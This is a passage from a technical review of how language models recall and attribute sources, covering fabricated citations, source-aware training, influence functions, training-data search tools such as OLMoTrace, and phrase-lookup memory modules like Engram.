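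The prompt asked for a correct reference for a claim, but both rates measure only whether the model accurately recalled a real publication. Any real paper could count as a success, even if it didn't support the passage. In 50 of the 69 passages, the researchers had removed a fabricated reference that had appeared in the published literature, so there was no original paper to find.

Authors' names caused most of the errors in verifiable references. The journal was right in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had usually given the correct first author and invented the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced verifiable references about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of responses), but Opus 4.6 was correct in every field 54.6% of the time, the best result in the study, and Sonnet 4.5 only 19.9%. Claude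 Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, partly because it refused 52.1% of the requests. When it answered, it fabricated 21.3% of the references.

### Papers that many other papers cite

Models recall some references much better than others. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked the 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 named a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

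For the real papers, Niimi scored how similar each reference was to the true record, with 1 as a perfect match, and compared the score with the paper's citation count. The fitted line was

$$\text{similarity} \approx 0.129 + 0.088 \ln(\text{citations})$$

This gives about 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations and 0.94 for one with 10,000. Citation count is a proxy for how often a reference appeared in GPT-4.1's training text, which outsiders can't measure.

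Niimi also reports two citation thresholds. One is about 90 citations, where a second fitted curve rises most steeply. The other is 1,248, the lowest citation count in the group of papers that the model reproduced almost perfectly. The model still made errors on papers above the higher threshold, including ones with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. The last of these is Ian Goodfellow's "Generative adversarial networks", which has almost the same title as an earlier paper by the same lead author. The model listed Goodfellow and his co-authors but added "A Review and New Perspectives", which is in neither paper's title. Cross-talk between similar entries in an associative memory would produce this kind of blend, but we can't confirm the cause from the output alone.

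The model began to give accurate titles and first authors at lower citation counts than accurate co-authors and journals, which rarely appear outside reference lists. Accuracy on the publication year had no clear relation to citation count, and Niimi suggests that the model estimates the year from the topic. The prompt may be a simpler explanation, because it specified recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023. The model gave that year in all four errors Niimi examines in detail.

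A model learns a reference mainly from other documents that cite it. The papers it cites most accurately are therefore the ones mentioned in the most other documents, so a correct reference to one of them is especially weak evidence that the model learned anything from the paper itself.

### Neurons that predict invented fields

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) looked inside a model for the causes of these errors. They first had nine open models generate 108,000 references on computer science topics. Authors were again the hardest field to get right. When asked for 15 references at a time, no model got the authors right in more than 14% of them. The citation style made no measurable difference.

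Chen and colleagues then trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-32B's activations to detect errors in each field of a reference. The probes scored 0.81 to 0.92 on the field they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59, close to chance, on other fields. They conclude that the model represents errors in different fields differently. If so, the model doesn't store a reference as a single record that it either finds or misses. However, a probe trained on authors' names might fail on years simply because names and numbers produce very different activations.

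Next, they searched about 1.8 million MLP neurons for those whose activity predicted errors in a particular field. They kept between 30 neurons (for DOIs) and 224 (for titles), then switched them off or amplified them while the model wrote new references. These are the shares of references with each field correct:

| Field | No change | Field's neurons switched off | Field's neurons amplified fourfold | Random neurons switched off |
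| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Journal or conference | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Switching off the neurons associated with a field improved accuracy for titles and authors but not for years or journals. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so a gain of six percentage points is about six references. Amplifying the neurons had larger effects, but these weren't always limited to one field. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%. The experiment shows that changing these neurons can disrupt a reference, but not that they store titles or authors. It also didn't test links between claims and their sources.

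### Adding identifiers to the training text

Most research on unaided citation tests models not specifically trained to cite. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) counts 18 such studies and only seven that change the training data or the model. Putting web addresses before documents, as in the metadata experiments, improves learning but doesn't teach a model to output the addresses.

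In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to name its source documents. They generated a collection called BioCite, with 100,000 short documents that each give a few facts about two to four invented people. Every fact appears in only one document, so each question has one right source. A document's identifier joins the first three letters of each person's last name, with the names in random order. For example, a document about Marleigh Austin, Isaiah Brown, Lora Johnston and Kyle Goodwin has the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh".

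The model, TinyLlama, has 1.1 billion parameters and had already trained on ordinary text. The method has two stages:

1. **Learning the documents:** The model trains on all 100,000 documents with their identifiers inserted, and learns to predict the identifiers like any other text.
2. **Learning to cite:** The researchers fine-tune the model on questions about half of the documents. Each answer ends with the identifier of the document that supports it.

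They then ask the model about the other half of the documents. The model has trained on these documents and their identifiers, but never on a question whose answer cites them. To cite them correctly, it has to use links it formed in the first stage.

The position of the identifier made a large difference. Putting it at the start of each document led to poor citations, as expected from the toy memory, but putting it once at the end also failed. The researchers think the end position taught the model to predict the identifier from the whole document, but a question contains only one fact.

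The model could cite a document when the document's identifier followed every sentence in it. It could also do this with a single identifier at the end if the researchers trained it to recite the rest of the document before citing it. In their example, the model answers that Joslyn Valdez studied at Harvard, recites the document's next sentence, which is about Ellie Kemp's career, and then gives the identifier.

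When a document identifier followed every sentence in the training data, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those, so it got both right about 42% of the time. The researchers limited its citations to identifiers from the training data, so it couldn't invent one.

The model also needed several versions of each document with the sentences in different orders. Repeating the facts in other documents improved its answers but not its citations. A likely reason is that, after the first sentence, the model can copy the identifier from earlier in the document. Reordering puts different facts first, so the model has to predict the identifier from each of them. Khalifa and colleagues also had to stop the model from attending to other documents in the same training sequence, because otherwise it linked identifiers to the wrong text.

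Last names in the identifiers could reveal the right document, but probably not often. The collection has 557 last names and an average of about three people per document, so a given name should appear in roughly 540 documents. Guessing among them would succeed about 0.2% of the time. When the researchers compared questions about different people with the same last name, the model's top ten citations overlapped very little. They also replaced the identifiers with random eight-digit numbers, and the model still named the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers. This is good evidence that the weights had stored links to documents.

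### From invented biographies to real documents

BioCite's documents average only 57 tokens and use one fixed sentence for each kind of fact. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach on about 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents. They identified each document by its title and created new titles for documents that had none or shared one with another document.

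The baseline, passive indexing, adds the title after each passage of up to 768 tokens. Active indexing adds synthetic text in two forms, both written by a separate model. The first form teaches the model being trained to go from source to fact. It consists of questions that name a document, such as "According to the page 'White House', when was the White House built?", with answers drawn from that document. The second form teaches it to go from fact to source. It combines related passages from several documents into one answer, with the right title after each statement. The model being trained then goes through a second stage of training on questions with cited answers, as in the BioCite experiment.

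The table shows citation precision for Qwen2.5-7B, the share of its citations that were right:

| Training before the model learned to cite | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Invented documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Passive indexing | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Title after every fact | 20.5% | 11.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Active, source to fact | 26.7% | 18.6% | 23.6% | 12.6% |
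| Active, fact to source | 31.4% | 28.0% | 30.8% | 21.6% |
| Active, both directions | 30.9% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 24.4% |

Repeating the identifier after every fact had worked in BioCite but hardly helped here. Judging by the toy memory, training from source to fact shouldn't teach a model to output titles, yet it helped a little. This may be because many of the training questions mention the subject before the title, so the model could also learn to predict titles from subjects. In the three-billion-parameter model, training in this direction alone raised precision to only 3.0% on scientific papers and 3.9% on invented documents.

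The columns use two different standards for a correct citation. For Wikipedia and web pages, a citation counts as correct if the document supports the statement, even if the model learned the fact elsewhere. For the other two columns, the model has to name the particular document behind the question. This second standard is slightly too strict, because in a separate check, 7% of answers cited a different document that also supported them.

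Even the scientific papers aren't a clean test of provenance. The model's answers scored 65.9 out of 100 for accuracy without the extra training and 66.6 after active indexing. It had apparently learned most of the facts before it saw the indexed papers, so the training taught it which paper to cite for facts it could already supply. The invented documents are a better test because the model couldn't have seen them before, but it may have guessed many of the answers. It answered 24.2% of the questions correctly without training on the documents and 31.9% afterwards.

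Huang and colleagues tested separately whether a model could recall an identifier and whether it could use it, with a model trained only on the invented documents:

| What the model received | Passive indexing | Passive indexing, more repetitions | Active indexing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The full document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| The question and the correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
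| The question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

The figures show how often the model's top choice was the right title. More repetitions helped the model memorise each document's title, but didn't help it choose which title to cite for an answer. Another method, which restated the facts in varied wording but gave the model no practice at citation, also did worse than active indexing. The model seems to need both varied statements of each fact and practice at connecting them to titles. Performance was still improving when there was 16 times as much synthetic text as original text.

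### Tags for whole datasets

Developers who want to know why a model behaves badly may not need the exact document. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to name the dataset that an answer came from. The five datasets covered invented authors, medical questions, common misconceptions, harmful requests and multiple-choice questions about weapons. Each training example appears twice, once as an ordinary question and answer, and once with a trigger before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. The model therefore gives a tag only when a developer adds the trigger.

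Two models with eight billion parameters named the right dataset about 96% of the time, but a separate classifier with one billion parameters that was given only the answers scored 98% and 99%. The datasets are so different that the answers alone are enough to tell them apart. The tests also included questions held out of training. A correct tag on a medical question that the model had never seen shows that the question resembles those in the medical dataset, and can't be a record of where the model learned that answer.

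Mo and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of matching by converting questions from two datasets into multiple choice with one-letter answers. Their models still named the dataset reliably, while methods that compared the answers with the training text failed badly. But those methods were given only the letter, while the models were also given the question. A classifier given both would have been a fairer baseline. In another test, the models tagged newly written questions about the invented authors with 100% accuracy, but only one dataset was about those authors.

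A more detailed version gave each of 199 invented authors a separate numbered tag, and the models still did well. Nobody could guess which number belongs to which author, so the models must have learned the links between authors and tags. But the author's name may be enough to retrieve the tag, whatever fact the question concerns. The probes for training order had a similar limitation.

### Comparing scale, accuracy and cost

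| | Khalifa and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Mo and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the model names | One of 100,000 short invented documents | The title of a real or invented document | One of five datasets |
| Largest model tested | 1.1 billion parameters | 14 billion | 8 billion |
| Accuracy | 47.3% of correct answers | 24.4% of citations for invented documents in Qwen2.5-7B, 36.2% in Llama 3.1 8B | About 96% of test questions |
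| Extra training | About 80% more tokens with an identifier after every sentence, plus reordered copies | Seven times as much synthetic text as original text | A second version of each example |

The dataset tags have by far the highest accuracy, but identifying a dataset is much easier than identifying a document. Choosing one of five equally likely datasets takes about 2.3 bits of information, while choosing one of 100,000 documents takes about 17. Mo and colleagues say it is still unknown whether their method would scale to millions of overlapping sources.

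Active indexing took 320 GPU-hours for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 43 for passive indexing. Unlike search, it adds no computation when the model answers a question. Huang and colleagues estimate that a search-based system processes about 130 times as many input tokens per question. But search can be much more accurate. On the invented documents, a system with good retrieval answered 62.2% of questions correctly, compared with 31.9% for the model that relied on its weights.

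Training a model to cite can also make it worse at other things, though the identifiers aren't always the cause. When Huang and colleagues trained a model only on the invented documents, its perplexity on Wikipedia text (higher is worse) rose from 6.7 to 32.2 even without titles. With passive indexing it rose to 54.3, but with active indexing only to 26.5. Mo and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell in both their models, from 58.6% to 52.1% in Llama 3 8B and from 70.1% to 68.7% in Qwen3 8B. They didn't report MMLU scores for models with the same training but no tags, so it is unclear how much the tags contributed.

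Tagging only some of the training data would reduce the overhead. Khalifa and colleagues suggest choosing sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia.

### A stored link or a plausible match?

A title describes its document, so a model can cite the right document by matching the topic of a question to a title. Huang and colleagues found a case where this matching failed. When asked how Boston was addressing unequal access to technology, their model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", but the answer was in a document about Boston's infrastructure plans with a less obviously relevant title.

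To see how much the model relied on such matches, they measured how similar each question and answer was to all 6,822 titles. They then grouped the questions by where the right title ranked:

| Average rank of the right title | Citation precision |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 55.9% |
| 10 | 49.6% |
| 60 | 40.1% |
| 761 | 40.0% |

The model did better when titles were obvious, but it was still right 40% of the time when hundreds of other titles looked like better matches, so it must have learned something about which title belonged to which document. But it could have linked each title to its document's general subject rather than to individual facts, and that would be enough to name the right title when asked about that subject.

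Replacing titles with meaningless identifiers would remove the clues that titles give, but such identifiers are harder for models to learn from real documents. In a preliminary experiment on scientific papers, a model with one billion parameters chose the right title for a full document 53.3% of the time. When the identifiers were numbers that grouped similar papers together, it chose correctly only 2.0% of the time. The random numbers in BioCite worked much better, perhaps because its documents were short and simple.

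A more direct control would be to train two copies of a model on the same documents, but with the titles of two documents swapped in the second copy's training data. If the model only matches topics to titles, both copies will cite the same title for a fact from either document. If it has stored a link between the fact and its source, the second copy will cite the swapped title, even when the original title fits the fact better.

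The questions also need careful wording. According to *DataDignity* (2026), a study of outside methods for tracing answers, shared rare names and distinctive phrases can make simple text matching look like successful attribution. The study therefore includes similar but incorrect documents among the candidates. For a model that cites from memory, the hardest incorrect document to rule out would be another one about the same person.

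Suppose document 5347 gives Lora Johnston's employer and document 8126 gives her birthday, with both numbers chosen at random. If asked which document gives her birthday, a model that has learned only which documents mention her would be right about half the time. A model that has linked each fact to its document should do better. BioCite already spreads many people's facts over several documents, so researchers could run this test without writing new documents.

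## Can outside methods trace a fact to its training documents?

Teaching a model to cite requires developers to change how they train it. Outside methods leave the model unchanged but require a copy of the training documents. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between methods that insert markers before training and methods that infer a source afterwards.

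A researcher with the training documents can score each one as a possible source, so tracing may succeed even when the model can't name the source. In the toy memory of the disputed mountain, for example, someone with the guidebook could enter its key, $k+a$, and get a stronger response than for a book the memory had never stored.

### Stating a fact and changing an answer

An eight-billion-parameter model correctly completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa". Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched the model's training data for the passage with the most influence on this answer. The top result was a biography of Alemayehu Mariam, a political scientist in California. The passage doesn't include Shumye's place of death, but it may have helped the model guess Shumye's nationality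 from his first name.

Chang and colleagues use "attribution" for finding documents that state a fact and "influence" for finding documents that affect the model's answer. *TRAK* (2023) makes the same distinction between fact tracing and behaviour tracing. The two searches may find different documents, so which one is useful depends on whether a reader wants to check a claim or a developer wants to know why the model gave an answer.

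### What influence functions estimate

The direct way to measure a document's effect is to retrain the model without it and compare the answers. Doing this for every document is impossible for a large model, so influence functions estimate the result from the finished model:

$$I(z,q) = \nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is a training document and $q$ is a question with its answer. The loss $L$ is high when the model gives the text a low probability, and the gradient $\nabla L$ shows how the loss changes as each weight changes. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. If the document had counted for more in training by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the loss on the answer would change by about $-\varepsilon I$, so a positive score $I$ means that the document made the answer more likely. Removing the document from a training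 set of $n$ documents would raise that loss by about $I/n$.

The Hessian $H$ accounts for the rest of the training data. Without it, the score would only measure whether the document and the answer pull the weights in the same direction. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvature 100 for the first and 1 for the second. The answer's gradient is $(1,1)$, document A's is $(3,0)$ and document B's is $(0,1)$. The dot product gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1. Dividing by the curvature lowers A's score to 0.03 and leaves B's at 1. Removing A would hardly move the first weight, because many other documents hold it in place.

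The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists further problems. The usual corrections make the formula estimate something other than the effect of removing a document. That effect also varies with the randomness of training, and looking at one document at a time can miss the combined effect of a group.

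For a model with eight billion weights, $H$ would have 64 billion billion entries, so Chang and colleagues' method, TrackStar, uses approximations. It compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the products between gradients. It estimates the curvature from the gradients, and gives less weight to directions that all the test questions share, such as their common sentence template. It also scales every gradient to length one, because otherwise long, irrelevant passages tend to rank highest. The compressed gradients for 365 million passages still took up 87 terabytes.

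Some developers retrieve the training passages most similar to an output instead of estimating influence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that does this because inverting the Hessian was intractable at that scale. The paper states clearly that this doesn't estimate the effect of removing a passage.

### Searching the text instead

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. It searches that data for exact matches and does not use the model's weights. The largest OLMo model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

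OLMoTrace is fast because it sorts every position in the training text in advance, alphabetically by the words that follow it, so that all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. For each position in the model's response, one lookup then finds the longest run of words that also occurs in the training text. The system keeps the longest and most unusual runs, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the system highlighted the phrase and showed documents that contained it, often with a link to the original web page.

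Exact matching is very reliable for copied text. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), a similar tool found the source document for 357 of 360 copied passages. The other three each appeared in more than ten documents, and the tool retrieved at most ten. But exact matching can fail after small changes to the text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in longer code passages often keeps OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first. The same problem arises when a model paraphrases a fact.

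Liu and colleagues warn against reading a match as a cause of the output, or even as evidence for it. A training document can contain a phrase from the output even if the model would have answered just as well without that document.

### FTRACE

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) introduced FTRACE, the first benchmark for tracing a model's facts to its training data, in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They further trained mT5, a model from Google, on Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts they state. They selected facts that the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards, and counted the sentences stating each fact as its true sources.

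For each fact, a method had to rank the true sources against a few hundred other sentences. The score was the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is one divided by the rank of the first true source, averaged over all facts. A method scores 1 if it always ranks a true source first, and 0.5 if the first true source is always in second place.

The comparison included BM25, a standard search formula that counts the words a document shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. It scored 0.78 without access to the model. TracIn leaves out the Hessian and adds up gradient products from several points in training. It scored 0.49 with checkpoints from the further training and 0.62 with earlier ones. Comparing the model's internal representations of the sentences gave scores of up to 0.64.

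TracIn scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88 on invented facts about numbered entities, written to reduce shared wording. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that real facts are harder for gradient methods partly because of saturation, where a fact that the model already predicts well leaves almost no error to trace, as in the error-driven memory.

### Tracing through a whole training set

Chang and colleagues went much further by searching everything their model had trained on, 160 billion tokens of web text. For each of 5,415 facts, they judged each method's top ten passages in two ways. They used a separate model to check whether each passage stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

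| Method | MRR for passages that state the fact | Facts with such a passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko (compares meaning) | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

TrackStar was much better than BM25 at finding text that changed the answer, but much worse at finding statements of a fact. In a smaller search of Wikipedia sentences, even those labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

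Many of the passages TrackStar selected were partly related to the fact. For facts whose two entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the selected passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the entities' names. For a question about the native language of a Dutch poet, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Other passages were unrelated to the fact, such as the top one for Cadillac's founding in Detroit, which was an advertisement for a comedy podcast.

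I don't think the extra training step shows which documents taught the model a fact. It measures how much a finished model can still learn from a passage, which may be little if the model already learned the fact from it. The test also favours TrackStar, which ranks passages by gradients from the same finished model, and those gradients largely determine the effect of one more step. The gap between the two kinds of document narrowed as models got larger and trained for longer, but it didn't close.

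### Taking the documents away

Retraining without the chosen documents is a better test of what happened in training. *TRAK* introduced another gradient method, also called TRAK, and ran this test on FTRACE with a small mT5 model and 50 questions. Removing the sentences that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 34%, compared with 12% for the sentences labelled as stating the facts and 10% for those selected by BM25.

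Surprisingly, a model can keep many facts after losing the sentences that state them. Some labels may be missing. The model may also combine other facts, inferring that a pyramid is in Egypt because the pyramid is in Giza and Giza is in Egypt. Or it may learn a pattern from similar sentences. For example, a sentence explaining that someone from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help it work out what to call someone from Korea.

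Sindlinger and colleagues ran a larger version of this test by training models from scratch. They first trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For the facts it learned, they removed every sentence that mentioned both entities in a fact, and those that mentioned only one if that entity was fairly rare. They then trained a new model on the remaining text. On the 3,221 facts with at least ten supporting sentences in the original text, accuracy fell from 20.5% to 17.3%.

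This small drop is the net result of larger gains and losses. The original model knew about 660 of these facts, and the new one failed on 261 of them, so it must have gained about 158 that the original got wrong. Some gains probably came from removing wrong answers from the text. For example, with "Warsaw" largely gone, the model could more easily give "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some of the gains and losses may also be random, because each model was trained only once. Still, the new model got about 60% of the originally known facts right without their most obvious sources.

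The removed sentences probably did matter for the 261 lost facts, and the researchers tested whether influence functions would find them. With an approximation called K-FAC, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities, and 66% mentioned one. Some of the sentences with one entity may have helped, and they are far more common to begin with. But 22% of the top sentences were fragments such as a city and a date, which probably ranked highly because scaling all gradients to the same magnitude favours very short text.

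Unlearning trains a finished model to forget chosen data, which takes less compute than retraining the model without that data. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used it on OLMo3-7B in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*. They found influence scores for single documents too noisy, so they added up the scores within each of 576 combinations of topic and format. Making the model forget topics with high scores for a benchmark, such as literature for a test of social reasoning, lowered its performance on that benchmark more than making it forget random documents did. This supports tracing an ability to a kind of text, which is much less specific than tracing a fact to a document. Forgetting a document also isn't the same as never having trained on it, so the researchers call the validation partial.

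### Many documents, one fact

If five documents state a fact and any three are enough to teach it, removing any one changes nothing. Each document therefore has zero influence by this measure, even though the model learned the fact only from those five. A database can use why-provenance to list every sufficient combination of sources, but testing each combination for a language model would require a separate training run.

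In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how repetition affects tracing. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns, and varied the number of documents per fact. For a fact with $N$ documents, they measured the share of those documents that a method ranked in its top $N$. As $N$ rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's share fell from about 90% to below 10%, while that of EK-FAC, a close relative of K-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the questions reduced TRAK's share almost to zero.

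Part of the problem is how the methods score a document. Only a few tokens express the fact, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their effect. The usual loss makes this worse because a token's gradient shrinks along with its error, so a token that expresses the fact hardly counts once the model predicts it confidently. Yu and colleagues used a loss that removes this effect, and scored each document by its top ten tokens. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, a simple gradient method found 100% of those documents with these changes, up from 1%.

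The new loss also helped in retraining tests on FTRACE. Removing the training examples TRAK selected lowered accuracy by 40% with the new loss, compared with 8% for the standard version. The original TRAK paper reported 34%, so these results evidently depend a lot on the implementation. Even so, some of the earlier failures came from the scoring, not from missing information in the weights.

### Invented articles and entities that appear once

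*DataDignity* treats tracing as a search problem. The researchers continued training nine models, with one to eight billion parameters, on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and rewritten versions of them. They asked the models short questions about the articles and had different methods rank the documents for each response. A method succeeded if any correct version of the article was in its top ten.

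Their best method is a small network that learns to match responses with documents, using the model's activations and ordinary text similarity. It trained on 80% of the articles and was tested on the rest:

| How the researchers asked the question | Best search method | Trained matcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directly | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Within a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
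| With many words replaced | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Indirectly | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

The matcher clearly beats ordinary search, but it needs thousands of responses whose sources are already known, which nobody has for a normal model. It also measures how well a document fits a response, not whether the document caused it. The paper describes a high rank as evidence of support, not as a definitive causal claim. A simpler method that combined activations with text similarity averaged 42.3%, and nearly all of the gain from combining them came from the text.

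*LUMOS*, from October 2026, instead starts by counting how often entities appear in OLMo 2's public training data, then asks the models four-option multiple-choice questions about them. For entities that appeared only once, the seven-billion-parameter model was right 54% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter model 68%, compared with 25% for guessing. A probe on the smaller model's activations scored 84% at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers conclude that the model stores rare facts it can't express, but the probe's task was different, so its 84% isn't directly comparable with the model's 54%.

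An entity that appears once has only one candidate document, which makes it an unusually good case for tracing. But *LUMOS* counts exact matches of a name, so it can miss documents that use another name for the same entity. The model might also answer correctly from general knowledge of the topic. Training a second model without the document would show whether the document affected the answer, but *LUMOS* doesn't include that test.

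### What a successful trace would show

If removing a document and retraining reliably makes a model lose a fact, the document helped teach it that fact. This finding about the model's training history could help a developer find the origin of an error, or support a writer's claim that the model learned from their work.

Tracing a fact to its training documents wouldn't show that the model holds a record of the source. BM25 searches for documents that state the fact without using the model, so it would return the same list for a model that had never trained on them. Influence functions do use the weights, so their success would show that the weights still carry some trace of what the model learned from the document. But the document's identity comes from the researcher's files. TrackStar's 87-terabyte index is over 5,000 times the size of the model's weights, assuming two bytes per weight.

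Suppose the training text didn't include web addresses, and someone swapped the addresses of two documents in those files after training. Every outside method would then give the wrong address for both documents, and no one could detect the mistake from the weights.

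## Can facts be moved into a separate store, and does the store keep sources?

Some developers change a model's design so that it looks things up in a table or database. This could separate facts from the rest of the network without attaching a source to any of them, so we have to check both whether the facts are separate and whether they have sources.

### A table indexed by phrases

An ordinary transformer spends several early layers working out what a familiar phrase refers to. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, give an example from earlier work in which a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the last word, the first three layers represent a country, the next two an unspecified princess, and only the sixth represents Diana. The researchers, from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, built a module called Engram that replaces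 some of this work with a lookup:

1. The module merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. At each position in the text, it takes the last two tokens and the last three.
3. Eight hash functions (fixed formulas that turn text into numbers) convert each of these short sequences into row numbers, one for each of eight tables.
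4. The module joins the rows it finds into one long vector, $e$.
5. A gate scales the result before the module adds it to the residual stream.

If $h$ is the residual stream at that position, the gate is

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{h \cdot W_K e}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

after rescaling both vectors to a standard size. Here $d$ is their length, $W_K$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The module adds $\alpha W_V e$ to the stream, where $W_V$ is another learned matrix. (The original version also passes this through a small extra filter.) If the fraction in the formula is 2, the gate lets 88% of the vector through, and if it is −3, only 5%.

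The row numbers depend only on the last few tokens, but the gate depends on everything the model has read so far. The gate can therefore suppress a row that doesn't fit the context.

DeepSeek has since used Engram in a much larger model. The model's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes two Engram modules with 196 billion parameters in total. The modules also look up four-token sequences, and each table has about 16 million rows. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the gates in this model and found that they were generally small for common phrases and large for rare names. For the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate was 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers".

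### What happens without the table

Cheng and colleagues tested what the table contributes by switching off its output in a trained model. The model kept 29% to 44% of its original performance on factual benchmarks, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's parametric knowledge.

They caution that switching off the table could add noise, especially on tasks that mix several abilities, because the model never trained without it. So they concentrated on the two kinds of task at the extremes.

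Another possible explanation for the result is that the table helps the model recognise an entity whose facts are in later layers, much as Yona and colleagues described their entity cells as access points. Without the table, the model would not recognise the author or film in a question, so it could not recall anything about it. Reading comprehension would suffer much less, because the model can copy an answer from a passage even if it doesn't recognise the entity.

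Two of Cheng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Layer 5 of their model most resembled layer 12 of a comparison model without a table, which suggests that the table lets the model put names together in fewer layers. The table also added little factual knowledge. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, but the model with the table had 5.7 billion of them in it. With the table, accuracy rose from 48.8% to 50.7% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 19.2% to 19.4% on PopQA, which asks about less popular entities. It rose more on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, from 50.9% to 55.9%.

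Chen and colleagues found a similar dependence in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Setting its tables to zero lowered PopQA accuracy from 52.4% to about 15.6%, though its wrong answers were still well formed. They also compressed the tables to about one bit per number, a gentler test because every row stays roughly right. This lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points overall, by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of entities and by 1.5 for the most popular. With the compressed tables, the model attributed *The Pianoplayers* to Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess. Precise rows evidently matter most for obscure entities, but an imprecise row could make it harder to recognise the entity as well as to recall the fact.

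Further training would help decide between the explanations. If a model with its table switched off recovered the old facts after a little training on unrelated text, those facts were probably in the rest of the network all along.

### Why a row is neither a fact nor a source record

A fact such as Diana's year of birth connects a subject, a relation and an object, but an Engram row corresponds only to a short run of tokens. At the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales", the longest sequence the original design uses is "Princess of Wales", which is the same for every holder of the title. The model has to work out from the context which princess it is. The row also can't depend on whether the rest of the question is about her birthday or her children.

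A single row can be a mixture of unrelated phrases. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 99,092 different tokens after merging, which gives about 9.8 billion possible pairs. With 16 million rows in a table, about 600 possible pairs share each row. Most of these pairs never occur in real text, and two phrases that share a row in one table rarely share rows in the other seven.

The store doesn't keep sources either. Training changes a row when one of its phrases appears in a document, so a row for a rare name may contain the effects of only a few documents. A document's effects are much more localized here than in an ordinary weight matrix. But the row is still a sum of corrections, and it doesn't identify the documents they came from.

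### Updating a fact through a phrase table

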